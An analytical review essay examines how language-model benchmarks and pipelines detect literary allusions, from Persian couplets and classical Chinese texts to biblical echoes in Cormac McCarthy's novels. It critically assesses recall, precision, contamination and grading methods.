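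A Chinese benchmark from July 2026 replaces the similarity search with language models that read both texts in full. In *Beyond Similarity*, Wang, Si and Wang (2026) had twelve models compare the *Analects* of Confucius with the *Book of Han*, a history from the first century CE. For each borrowing, a model had to quote the exact words from both texts, and a program rejected quotations that did not appear there. Three experts judged the suggestions and accepted 2,533 of 3,489. Precision ranged from 56% to 93% across the models. The benchmark can't show how many borrowings all twelve models missed, because the experts judged only those that at least one model had proposed.

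About a quarter of the accepted pairs (25.8%) share no three-character string. Wang and colleagues tested an embedding search on these pairs and gave it the exact words of the borrowing, which it would not have in practice. It ranked the right sentence in its top ten for 61.0% of them, compared with 91.7% for pairs with nearly identical wording. In one case, the search ranked the source 232nd out of 1,470 sentences for an imperial edict that recalls Confucius's advice about attracting people from far away. Wang and colleagues stress that the two phrases share no characters, but the edict's characters for "distant" and "come" are variants of those in the *Analects*, so a program that standardised such variants would have found an overlap.

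Of the two experts who judged every suggestion, one accepted 55.3% and the other 99.4%. The third expert settled their disagreements. On the pairs that both accepted, the two mostly agreed about whether the borrowing was a quotation or a paraphrase (kappa 0.71) and whether the writer had signalled the source (0.77). They agreed much less about the purpose of the borrowing (0.32), for example whether a courtier who praises a prince in Confucius's words is supporting an argument or applying a standard to the prince. A benchmark of this kind can therefore test fairly reliably a model's judgement of how closely a writer followed the source, but not its judgement of the borrowing's purpose.

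## Asking models to name an allusion

The search programs had access to the earlier texts, but a chat model given only the later passage has to recall the source. Recalling it is much easier when the writer names the person or story alluded to.

### References that carry a name

In *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature*, Poibeau (2024) tested the easy case by having GPT-4o tag references to Greek and Roman myth with labels such as "deity", "hero" and "location". In 200 examples chosen at random from nineteenth-century French novels, the model found 98% of the references and annotated more than 95% accurately.

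Poibeau's printed examples come from Proust. In one, the Princesse de Guermantes is as beautiful and light as Diana, and GPT-4o correctly tagged Diana as a deity. It did worse on a passage about disenchantment, in which geographers take us to Calypso's island and archaeologists dig up the palace of Minos, but Calypso is now only a woman and Minos only a king. GPT-4o tagged "Calypso" as a place both times, although the second mention refers to the goddess. It also tagged Minos as a god in the sentence where Proust denies that he is divine. But when GPT-4o explained the passage, it correctly described Proust as mourning the loss of myth. Poibeau suspects that this explanation drew on online commentary.

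A model can find references like these by knowing a list of names. Poibeau's percentages also don't measure how often GPT-4o would give a false alarm, for example by tagging an ordinary character called Diane.

ChatGPT did far worse when Poibeau named a novel without supplying its text and asked for passages that mention Greek mythology. In late 2024 it usually invented the passages. Testers who ask a model to quote the source of an allusion from memory therefore need to check the quotation.

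### Knowing, choosing and naming

Many allusions contain no name. Persian literature, for example, is full of indirect references to prophets, lovers and kings. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs Through Persian Allusions* (Nobakhtian, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) tested eleven models on 200 couplets of classical Persian poetry from Ganjoor, an open online collection. Two teachers of Persian literature independently identified the allusions and agreed 84.5% of the time. Where the teachers disagreed, the researchers relied on online sources, including readers' discussions on Ganjoor.

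More than half of the couplets allude to religious stories. In one, Hafez begs God to cool the fire in his soul as God did for "Khalil", a title of Abraham, whom God saved from a fire. This couplet practically names its source, but others mention only a detail of the story they allude to.

The models' training data may include these famous couplets and explanations of them, so Nobakhtian and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write new prose passages of four to six lines, each alluding to a story from the couplets without naming it. Experts reviewed the passages and kept 75, rejecting any that were ambiguous or suggested the wrong story.

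Each model did three tasks:

- **Knowledge.** Given the name of an allusion, the model explained its source, story and meaning. There were 127 allusions, all from the couplets, and an expert accepted only complete and accurate explanations.
- **Multiple choice.** Given a passage and five possible allusions, the model picked one or answered that there was no allusion. The wrong options came from the same category of allusion or a related one.
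- **Open-ended recognition.** Given only the passage, the model named the allusion and explained what it contributed, or answered that there was none. The prompt said that the passage might contain an indirect allusion.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Nobakhtian and colleagues did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the new passages because another Claude model had written them.

| Model | Knowledge | Couplets, multiple choice | Couplets, open-ended | New passages, multiple choice | New passages, open-ended |
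|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 93.5 | 80.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.6 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7 | 91.0 | 72.5 | 94.6 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 64.0 | 92.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.2 | 88.5 | 58.5 | 89.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.6 | 88.5 | 58.5 | 90.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7 | 90.5 | 47.5 | 92.0 | 41.3 |
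| o1-mini | 63.8 | 84.0 | 40.5 | 86.6 | 40.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.9 | 74.0 | 39.0 | 69.3 | 40.0 |
| R1-distill Qwen-32B | 52.7 | 79.5 | 22.5 | 81.3 | 20.0 |

Every model did much worse when it had to name the allusion in an open-ended question than when it answered a multiple-choice one. On the couplets, the drop ranged from 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57 for R1-distill Qwen-32B.

### The women who cut their hands

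Nobakhtian and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the knowledge but fail to use it. Their main example is the story of Yusuf (the biblical Joseph) and Zulaika, his master's wife. She gives the women of the city fruit and knives, and when Yusuf appears they are so struck by his beauty that they cut their hands instead of the fruit. DeepSeek-R1 could explain this story and picked it correctly in several multiple-choice questions. But when a couplet mentioned the cut hands and the bergamot, a citrus fruit, without naming Yusuf or Zulaika, the model did not connect it to the story.

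Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar trouble with allusions to the wording of the Quran or of hadiths, the reported sayings of Muhammad. It often missed them when nothing in the couplet signalled a quotation, but identified them easily when given a list to choose from.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained all 127 allusions, so ignorance of the stories can't account for the 39 couplets it got wrong in the open-ended test. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 had identical knowledge scores and were half a point apart on multiple choice, yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 25 points higher at naming the allusions. Something other than knowledge must explain that difference. The direction of recall may be part of the explanation, since the knowledge test gives a model the name of a story and has it recall the details, while a couplet gives it a detail from which it has to recall the story.

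The multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence because the options help the model. GPT-4.1 named the allusion in 74% of couplets but scored 93.5% on multiple choice. Blind guessing explains only a little of that gap. If the model had guessed among the five options whenever it couldn't name the allusion, its score would have risen to about 79%. But a model can also make an informed guess by looking for words that the couplet and an option share. QwQ-32B could not explain the allusion to Hallaj, a mystic who was executed, but it chose the right answer for a couplet about him. Both the couplet and the correct option contained the word "gallows".

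The same weakness affects a question about Yusuf that Nobakhtian and colleagues print in full. The speaker of the couplet cuts an orange while drunk and is left with a weary hand. The right option is "The story of cutting hands when seeing Prophet Joseph". None of the other four options, which include the Day of Judgment and a prophet's camel, mentions hands or cutting, so a model could choose correctly even if its training data did not include the story.

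Shared words can also mislead. In another couplet, a tree uproots itself at the Prophet's command, and QwQ-32B chose the Prophet's ascension to heaven.

The gap between the two formats therefore combines failures of recall with help from the options. To separate them, a tester could ask the open-ended question first and, if the answer is wrong, give a hint that shares no words with the couplet, such as "Think of the story of Joseph". If the model then explains the image correctly, it had the knowledge but failed to use it the first time.

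### Newer models and remembered lines

The eleven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most tests of newer models measure related abilities. *Fùxì* (2025), a benchmark of ancient Chinese, requires models to name the sources of verses and famous quotations, which tests memory for a quoted line more than recognition of an indirect reference. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) includes a game in which models including GPT-5 write allusive clues, which tests making allusions rather than recognising them.

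The most relevant results come from *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), which gave models the poet's name and the first line of a couplet by Hafez or Saadi and had them either write the second line or choose it from three options. Both wrong options were by the same poet and in the same metre as the right one, and one was from the same poem. In some trials the model also saw a prose explanation of the couplet. In a smaller experiment, models continued Shakespeare's sonnets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

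| Model | Hafez, written | Hafez, chosen | Hafez with explanation, written | Hafez with explanation, chosen | Shakespeare, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5 | 92.9 | 51.6 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 66.0 | 7.1 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6 | 58.9 | 10.5 | 97.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 0.2 | 90.0 | 0.6 |

Gemma 3 12B could write almost none of Hafez's lines, even with the explanation, but the explanation raised its multiple-choice score to 90%. It must have been matching meanings rather than recalling the lines. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh warn that multiple-choice tests alone may overestimate how well a model can follow a conversation full of quotations and allusions.

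The problem also occurs outside poetry. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a similar gap in ordinary question answering for pruned models, which have had some of their parameters removed. Pruning damaged their open answers more than their multiple-choice answers in all four settings tested. In *Chengyu-Bench* (2025), a test of Chinese idioms, eight models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were over 95% accurate at judging whether an idiom was positive or negative, but filled a blank in a text with the right idiom on the first attempt at most 40% of the time. That drop somewhat overstates the problem, since more than one idiom may fit a blank.

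A model may also fail to write a line it has memorised. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh compared two small models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Gemma 2 9B continued 20.6% of Shakespeare's lines before the training and 4.6% after. The prompts also differed, so the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

Scores also vary widely with the literature tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued 96.3% of the Shakespeare lines and 3.6% of the Hafez lines. GPT-5.2 continued 44.5% of the Hafez lines but 2.6% of those by Saadi, who is also a central Persian poet. A model's score on allusions to one poet is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

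### Old stories in new passages

If the models had relied on remembered explanations of the couplets, they should have done worse on the new passages, and some did. In the open-ended test, DeepSeek-V3 fell by 17.4 points, GPT-4o mini by 14.5 and Gemma 3 27B by 12.5. The scores of DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and QwQ-32B changed by a point or less. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train these three to reason, rewarding them for good answers to problems. Nobakhtian and colleagues conclude that such training helps models recognise allusions in new contexts.

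GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash don't fit this account well. The researchers don't class either model as trained this way, yet GPT-4.1 gained 0.6 points and Gemini lost only 2. The scores of o1-mini and QwQ-32B were stable but low. Both models scored 40% on the new passages, below DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama, even after those models' scores had dropped.

The comparison between DeepSeek's two models is the better evidence for the claim. DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 8.5 points on the couplets and by 25.4 on the new passages. The two are closely related, so R1's extra reasoning training is a plausible cause. But this is a single pair, and with only 75 passages, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

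Nobakhtian and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, may fail to preserve cultural knowledge. They point to R1-distill Qwen-32B, which scored 50 points below DeepSeek-R1 on the couplets. But the smaller model started out as one of Alibaba's Qwen models and may never have had that knowledge. QwQ-32B, another Qwen model of the same size, scored even lower on the knowledge test.

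The new passages were less familiar than the couplets, but they were also longer and in prose, and experts had removed the ambiguous ones. The stories themselves were old, and the researchers left out the most obscure. GPT-4.1's steady score is good evidence that the model did not depend on having seen the exact couplets, but it does not show how the model would handle an allusion that critics have rarely discussed.

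Newer models can still have serious trouble with new texts on tasks other than naming allusions. For *Neo-Classic*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,406 poems by present-day writers in classical Chinese forms. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did roughly 20% to 50% worse on these than on historical poems when they matched the lines of a couplet or identified the author, while human experts did about equally well on both. Part of the drop in identifying authors was unavoidable, because a model can have learned in training who wrote a Tang poem but has to identify an unknown modern writer from samples of their style.

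### A test with no allusion-free passages

Nobakhtian and colleagues allowed the answer "no allusion", but every passage they chose or wrote contained one, so that answer was always wrong. The test therefore did not penalise a model for tending to find allusions everywhere. The open-ended score also does not distinguish between missing an allusion entirely and noticing one but naming the wrong story. DeepSeek-R1's mistake with the cut hands could have been either.

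Models may well name an allusion where there is none. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on Persian customs and superstitions, and most recognised appropriate behaviour but failed to reject clear violations. Cameron included null items in a small English test of allusion to guard against false alarms.

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch*, scored noticing an allusion separately from naming it. In their test of classical Chinese, the model first judges whether a text contains an allusion and then identifies which ones. A line in their training examples refers to the poet Liu Zhen, whose illness became a way of describing someone bedridden and poor. The paper's table gives results from March 2024, though the researchers may have updated those for AI Taiyan, a small model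 they built for classical Chinese.

| | Contains an allusion? (accuracy) | Which allusion? (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 81.57% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 72.56% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with a database of allusions | – | 0.47 |
| AI Taiyan | 89.39% | 0.76 |

GPT-4 came within ten points of the human annotators at noticing allusions but could hardly name any. Its score of 72.56% for noticing them is hard to interpret because Li, Hu and Wang do not give the proportion of texts that contain an allusion. If the proportion was high, a model could have scored nearly as well by always answering yes.

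The F1 of 0.09 may also understate what GPT-4 knew. The test treats naming as a choice among fixed labels, so a correct description under another name might earn no credit. The database would have supplied the accepted names along with the stories, and AI Taiyan had trained on answers that used such names. The human annotators, graduate and senior undergraduate students, could consult reference books.

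The results do show that a small specialised model can approach trained readers on a well-documented set of allusions.

### Grading with and without the answer

An open-ended test avoids the problem of answer options, but someone has to grade the answers. Nobakhtian and colleagues graded them by hand, then tested whether GPT-4o could do so. They compared its grades with the human ones, first without giving it the correct allusion and then with the allusion and a description.

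| Answers graded | Grader compared with the human verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o without the key | 80% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o with the key | 87% | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | GPT-4o without the key | 81% | 0.62 |
| QwQ-32B | GPT-4o with the key | 86% | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o with the key | 91% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a second person | 91% | 0.71 |

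Without the key, GPT-4o often accepted the wrong allusion. Human graders accepted 74% of Gemini's answers. GPT-4o agreed with them on 80% of the answers, but the published agreement and kappa imply that it accepted about 94%, including roughly three-quarters of the wrong ones. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o's grades would have thought that Gemini identified nearly every allusion correctly.

When GPT-4o had the answer key, its agreement with the human verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.84 across the eleven models. On Claude's answers, it agreed with those verdicts nearly as well as a second person did, which makes it a reasonable substitute for a human grader when the correct answer is known. The researchers compared two people's verdicts only on Claude's answers, so it is less clear whether GPT-4o graded the other models' answers as well as a person would.

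The answer key is less certain for the couplets on which the two teachers disagreed. A model that named a different but defensible allusion in one of these couplets would probably lose the mark, even if it explained its choice well.

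## Checking models against published scholarship: biblical allusion in Cormac McCarthy

A researcher can also build an answer key from allusions that critics have already documented. Cameron did this in April 2026 for the twelve novels of Cormac McCarthy, whose prose draws heavily on the King James Bible, the English translation of 1611. Critics have written about his use of the Bible since the 1970s, and a human review of their work produced a list of 115 allusions. Cameron then counted how many of these a series of programs and language models could find independently.

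### From shared words to a named verse

The system, which Cameron calls a pipeline, costs $50–80 to run and takes 8–12 hours. It works roughly as follows:

1. A program looks for rare words and phrases that McCarthy shares with the Bible, using inverse document frequency. The limit on rarity is looser for McCarthy's text, so that common biblical words in unusual combinations can count too.
2. The program compares embeddings of each word or phrase with up to four words on either side, to check that both texts use it in a similar sense. It then looks for places where several matches fall close together, such as two within 500 characters.
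3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, reads each pair of passages without knowing which words matched. It rates the connection strong, moderate, weak or none, and has to quote the phrases it relies on. Its prompt warns that a shared theme such as death or winter is not evidence.
4. GPT-5.4 analyses the pairs in more detail and explains what connects them.
5. Separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads McCarthy's prose with no Bible text beside it and flags wording, vocabulary or rhythm that sounds biblical. It names the likely verse from memory.
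6. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives each novel in full, together with about half the Bible at a time. It looks for further allusions and for mistakes in the earlier findings.
7. A program checks the biblical quotations against the actual text. GPT-5.4 then labels each finding as documented or undocumented, using an academic search service and a table compiled by hand from more than thirty publications.

The study takes its title from a dream in *All the Pretty Horses*. John Grady Cole dreams that horses come to an ancient site where the weather has removed any writing from the stones. The order in the horse's heart is more durable, because "it was written in a place where no rain could erase it". Cameron connects this with Jeremiah 31:33. In Jeremiah, God promises a new covenant to the Israelites, who have broken the old one, and says he will put his law "in their inward parts, and write it in their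 hearts".

The first two steps had little evidence of the connection, because "heart" and "written" are common words. The program also did not reduce words to their dictionary forms, so it would not have matched "written" with "write". Sonnet and Gemini could more easily find the connection, since neither needed a rare shared word. At the last step, the literature search found a 2017 book by Petra Mundik that discusses the dream in terms of Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement, but does not mention the new covenant. The finding therefore counts as undocumented.

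A biblical echo in the dream is plausible, but the wording does not single out Jeremiah. PEN America's extract from *All the Pretty Horses* includes a clause that Cameron's quotation omits, in which the horses carry a memory of such places "in their blood". That brings the dream a little closer to Jeremiah's "inward parts", but these verses of Jeremiah do not mention stone. The contrast between stone and heart is explicit in 2 Corinthians 3:3, and Cameron lists both passages as the expected answer in a later experiment. GPT-5's response in that experiment included another parallel, Shelley's "Ozymandias", a poem about a ruined statue and its inscription in a desert. Cameron calls the structure of the dream "unmistakably" Jeremiah's, yet places it among the examples whose intention is open to debate.

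### How much of the scholarship the pipeline recovered

Cameron's catalogue contains 349 allusions that echo the wording, imagery or rhythm of particular verses. The pipeline found 296 of them, not all 349 as the study's abstract states. Of those 296, 62 were already in the scholarship and 234 were not. The other 53 are documented allusions that the pipeline missed.

Recall against the scholarship is therefore 62 out of 115, or 54%, with a margin of error of about nine points. Cameron also breaks recall down by type. The descriptions in the table briefly explain Cameron's labels.

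| Type | What it involves | Documented | Recovered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register collision | biblical language in a passage of a different tone | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Direct quotation | the Bible's own words | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Inverted allusion | a biblical idea turned round | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Thematic transplantation | a biblical theme in a new setting | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Verbal echo | partly shared wording | 30 | 15 | 50% |
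| Parodic homage | comic or mocking imitation | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Transformed imagery | a biblical image reworked | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The highest and lowest recall figures, 80% and 30%, both rest on very few cases. If the pipeline had missed one more register collision, recall for that type would have dropped to 60%. The rows in the middle rest on more cases, and their figures are close together. The search found only half of the verbal echoes, a slightly smaller share than it found of the thematic ones, which is surprising for a search based on shared words.

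The 54% also leaves out the allusions that would have been hardest to find, because Cameron excluded those that share no wording with the Bible, such as a character who resembles Job. (The article gives their number as 253 in one place and 155 in another.) The pipeline used only one translation of the Bible, but Cameron thinks the phrase "witless paraclete" in *Outer Dark* may come from the New Jerusalem Bible. The pipeline also filtered out the Spanish in the border novels, along with any echo of a Spanish Bible.

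Comparing a model's answers with published scholarship measures recall only for the biblical allusions in McCarthy that critics have written about, since no one has a complete list. Critics write about the allusions they notice and find interesting, and these may be easier or harder for a model to find than the rest.

### Unseen passages and misjudged ones

A model can miss an allusion because it never receives the two passages together, or because it receives them and classifies them as unrelated. A better search would fix the first problem, but the second requires a model that is better at recognising allusions.

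Cameron went back through the missed allusions to find out why they were missed. In about 94% of cases, the matching program had not paired the McCarthy passage with any part of the Bible, so the models that compare pairs never received it. In *Suttree*, rubbish has "slid from the city on the hill", which recalls Matthew's "A city that is set on an hill cannot be hid". The words "city" and "hill" were too common to count as rare, and the phrase search failed because the biblical phrase has "set" in the middle. In *The Road*, the boy says "I am the one". Cameron hears God's "I am that I am" in this, but the boy's words are among the most common in English.

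In the remaining 6%, roughly, a model received the McCarthy passage paired with the wrong part of the Bible. Cameron found no case in which a model rejected the right pair, and concludes that the 54% reflects the mechanical search rather than the models' literary judgement.

This is too generous to the models, because Gemini was given every novel in full and both halves of the Bible. Its prompt asked for all the passages that echo, transform or allude to specific verses. It must have had "the city on the hill" and Matthew 5:14 in its input together, among hundreds of thousands of other words, and it did not report the connection. No model was shown the 94% as pairs of short passages, but Gemini did receive them within the full texts. Cameron's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the models rarely reject a documented allusion when someone has already paired the right passages.

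To know whether the models judge well, we also need to know how often they accept a wrong pair, because a model that accepted every pair would never reject a right one. In two of the cases where the model was given the wrong part of the Bible, it still rated the connection moderate. Cameron takes this as a sign that it had detected a thematic overlap, but it may equally show that the models are lenient, because the expected verse was not there and Haiku's instructions said that a shared theme was not evidence.

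Umphrey, Roberts and Roberts (2024) found this kind of leniency in an earlier experiment, reported in *Investigating Expert-in-the-Loop LLM Discourse Patterns for Ancient Intertextual Analysis*. They gave Claude Opus pairs of passages in ancient Greek, most of them from the Bible. One pair, Matthew 7 and 1 Peter 2, was a trap. Both passages use images of stone, but Peter's come from the Old Testament, which he quotes explicitly. The model's output presented Matthew as Peter's source and supported this with what the researchers call a convincing case, based on building metaphors, words for stumbling and the theme of two ways. These similarities were all real, but they were not evidence that Peter had used Matthew, since both writers were using an older text.

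The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked the model to list potential connections between the two passages. Umphrey and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. They call the claim of direct dependence a false positive, then write that the model produced valid candidates with no false positives. The second statement makes sense only if a candidate is just something for an expert to look into. That standard is reasonable for a research assistant, but not for a catalogue of allusions.

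Someone could separate the two kinds of failure directly by skipping the word search for a single novel and having the models judge every pair of passages from the novel and the Bible. Cameron estimates that there are only a few thousand such pairs, which current models could read in full. If the models found nearly all the documented allusions in that novel and accepted few unrelated pairs, Cameron's explanation would be right.

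### The findings nobody had documented

Comparison with published scholarship measures the pipeline's recall but not its precision. If the pipeline reports an allusion that no critic has mentioned, the scholarship can't show whether the allusion is real or a mistake. Schelb and colleagues have the same difficulty with their Latin benchmark.

The problem is much larger here, because 79% of what the pipeline found is undocumented. Its precision would be 21% if all 234 new findings were wrong, about 60% if half were right, and close to 100% if all were right. The study does not narrow this range, because no independent readers systematically judged the new findings. Cameron used Gemini to check them for false positives, but did not measure how often the models agreed with one another.

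Cameron discusses six of the new findings in detail, chosen to show the range of techniques. The strongest is in *Blood Meridian*, where McCarthy describes a gang of scalp hunters entering a Mexican village as "horsemen riding upon horses, all of them desirable young men". These ten words appear in the same order in Ezekiel 23:12. McCarthy almost certainly borrowed them, but it is less clear that he meant them as an allusion. Cameron remarks that the chapter is so obscure that even an attentive reader would probably miss the connection without a concordance. This obscurity makes coincidence unlikely, but it also casts doubt on whether McCarthy expected readers to recognise the source.

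In *Stella Maris*, a mathematician mentions language, art and mathematics to her psychiatrist, who replies that "the greatest of these I take it is mathematics". The joke depends on Paul's sentence about faith, hope and charity. The reply shares fewer words with its source than the previous example does, but many readers know the source.

In *Child of God*, a man's mules and plough vanish into a hole in the earth, and he crawls to where "the ground had swallowed them". The pipeline connected this with the Book of Numbers, in which the earth swallows Korah and his fellow rebels. Cameron admits that a reader could dismiss the resemblance because people often describe a collapse this way, but argues that both stories expose a community's guilt, since the hole in the novel leads the townspeople to a murderer's collection of bodies. A reader who needs this argument to see the allusion might reasonably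 reject it.

The six examples show that some of the new findings are good and others are debatable, but estimating how many there are of each would take a random sample. Specialists could judge 100 of the 234 without knowing which ones the models had rated highly. If they accepted 80, the margin of error would be about eight points or less. More than one specialist would be needed, because Wang and colleagues' two experts differed widely over borrowings from Confucius.

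Some findings may be "undocumented" because critics have not looked for them. McCarthy's last two novels, both from 2022, account for 35 of the findings, and Cameron found no scholarship on their biblical sources. The search could also have missed some publications, and Cameron could not obtain several relevant books.

Unknown precision matters for Cameron's larger aim, which is to compare how much different writers owe to the Bible. A raw count needs correcting for both kinds of error:

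estimated allusions = findings × precision ÷ recall

The pipeline found 18 cases of transformed imagery. If all 18 were right and recall was 30%, the novels would contain about 60. But that recall figure is based on three cases out of ten, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, and the total from about 30 to more than 160. If only half the findings were right, these totals would halve. The calculation also assumes that the models find undocumented allusions as easily as documented ones. Cameron proposes a fuller statistical model that would account for these uncertainties, and calls the current figures first estimates.

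### Planted verses

Contamination is a particular concern here because the models in the pipeline were probably trained on a good deal of McCarthy criticism. There is some evidence that models draw on outside knowledge even when given both texts. When Umphrey and colleagues had Claude Opus compare Matthew 7 with an early Christian letter that quotes Jesus, it mentioned sayings that were not in the chapter supplied. It stopped doing so when they removed the reference to Jesus. They conclude that the model both recalls known connections and compares the passages directly.

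Cameron tested for this with 13 short passages. Six were by McCarthy, three with documented allusions and three with allusions that only the pipeline had reported. Four were imitations of McCarthy that a different language model wrote minutes before the test, each with a planted echo of the King James Bible. The last three were imitations with no biblical echo, included as null items.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read every passage once. The prompt did not mention McCarthy. Its instructions were to identify any literary or biblical allusions, quotations or echoes, and to answer "uncertain" or "no allusion" rather than invent one. The table combines the three models' results.

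| Passages | Trials | Source named | Named with a hedge | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 documented | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 undocumented | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 with planted verses | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

On the nine null trials there was one false alarm, in which GPT-5 suggested Ecclesiastes but called the link uncertain. (The counts in the table follow the study's item-by-item results. Its summary table has slightly lower scores for the undocumented passages.)

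The hedged answer in the second row is Sonnet's response to the horse dream. It cited Jeremiah 31:33 and a verse in Hebrews that quotes it, but described the language as not close enough to claim a definite allusion. That reading is defensible, and whether it counts as a success depends on the scoring. Sonnet's miss was on a passage from *The Orchard Keeper* about "no olive branch but hard coin", which it linked to the parable of the Prodigal Son but not to Noah's dove.

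The planted passages are the most useful part of the experiment because nobody had written about them, so the models could not have memorised an explanation. Nobakhtian and colleagues also used newly written passages, but these alluded to well-known stories, whereas Cameron's contain altered wording from particular verses. Some answers did more than identify a phrase. In Matthew, Jesus says that no sparrow falls without God's knowledge and that the hairs of people's heads are numbered. One imitation numbered the sparrows instead of the hairs. GPT-5's answer identified the change, and Sonnet's described it as an "ironic inversion" of the original reassurance.

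So these models can recognise biblical wording in prose they have never seen, but the result covers only a narrow kind of allusion. Besides the sparrows, the planted verses were "All flesh is grass" from Isaiah, the rivers running into the sea and "nothing new under the sun" from Ecclesiastes, and "of few days and full of trouble" from Job. These are among the best-known lines in the Bible, and the last two are familiar even to people who have never read it. The verses certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, even though the passages did not. An echo of an obscure chapter, or one made in everyday words like "I am the one", would be a harder test.

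The passages may also have been easy because a language model wrote them. A model asked to include an echo may make it more obvious than a novelist would. Cameron gives no scores from human readers for comparison.

The small number of passages is another limit. The 12 successful trials involve only four passages, and three models succeeding on the same easy passage are not three independent pieces of evidence. The null result is weaker still, because a model that gave a false alarm on 30% of such passages would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all three passages right.

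Cameron acknowledges that the words "literary or biblical" in the prompt could have pushed the models towards the Bible, but thinks the effect was small because the models gave so few false alarms. The null items cannot fully settle this, because a hint about where to look can help a model identify a real source without making it invent one. A prompt that asked only whether anything in the passage came from elsewhere would better test whether the models notice biblical echoes without that hint.

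### The clocks that stopped at 1:17

The models did worst on a passage from *The Road* about the disaster that destroys the world: "The clocks stopped at 1:17". Some critics read the time as a reference to Revelation 1:17, in which John sees a vision of Christ and falls at his feet as if dead. Cameron writes that all three models missed this, although it is the most heavily documented reading in the experiment. Cameron treats the failure as the strongest single piece of evidence that the models were not relying on memorised criticism, which should have made this reading the easiest to find.

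The item-by-item results are less clear. GPT-5 and Sonnet missed the reference, but Gemini named Revelation 1:17 and called it uncertain. Gemini may have recalled a critic's reading or treated the time as a verse number.

A model may be able to explain a reading that it doesn't mention. DeepSeek-R1 could explain the story of Yusuf and Zulaika but did not recognise it from the cut hands alone. GPT-5 and Sonnet might likewise have explained the Revelation reading if asked about it by name. A follow-up question such as "What have critics said about the time in this passage?" would have shown whether they had learned the commentary but not used it.

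The models may also have considered the allusion to Revelation and found it weak. Reynolds News (2022) describes how some readers took the stopped clocks as a sign of an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, while the critic Carl James Grindley interprets the novel as a retelling of Revelation. McCarthy said that he had deliberately left the cause of the disaster ambiguous. Many books of the Bible have a verse 1:17, so the number alone does not identify Revelation. In Genesis, that verse describes God setting lights in the sky, which would suit the "long shear of light" that McCarthy mentions next. Choosing Revelation depends on knowing that the novel is about the end of the world, and the models saw only a short passage with no title. A cautious reader told to prefer "uncertain" over invention might not have mentioned Revelation either.

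The clocks passage alone also accounts for the overall pattern that Cameron relies on. If a hedged answer counts as half, the models scored 67% on the documented passages and 83% on the undocumented ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were remembering scholarship. Without the clocks passage, the documented score rises to 92%, above the undocumented one. The planted passages are good evidence that the models can recognise a familiar verse without commentary. Comparing documented and undocumented passages adds almost nothing to that evidence, and doesn't show how much commentary helped with the 62 documented allusions.

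The clocks illustrate a type of allusion that a search for shared words cannot find. The two passages share no significant words, and the connection, if McCarthy intended it, depends on how Bible verses are numbered.

### Negative controls

Null items are a form of negative control, a case where the researcher knows the effect is absent. Epidemiologists use such controls to check for bias in studies of drugs and disease. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the usual definition requires that the control have no causal connection to the thing under study and be open to the same sources of error.

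For a test of allusion, the first condition means that the writer did not use the source, and the second that the passage contains whatever tends to mislead the model. Cameron's null passages partly meet the second condition because they imitate McCarthy's old-fashioned vocabulary and long chains of "and". The low rate of false alarms on them suggests that the models did not treat prose as biblical just because it was solemn. But the passages describe a river crossing, a truck on a gravel road and the inside of a house. A more demanding set would include passages about floods, shepherds or burning bushes that do not refer to the Bible.

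The null passages also do not reproduce the pipeline's conditions. Each model read a null passage alone, but in much of the pipeline, a model reads a passage beside a piece of the Bible that a program chose because the two share vocabulary. Claude Opus wrongly derived Peter from Matthew in this arrangement. The models must also make very few errors, because they judge so many pairs. If they wrongly accepted 1% of 10,000 unrelated pairs, they would add 100 false findings to the catalogue.

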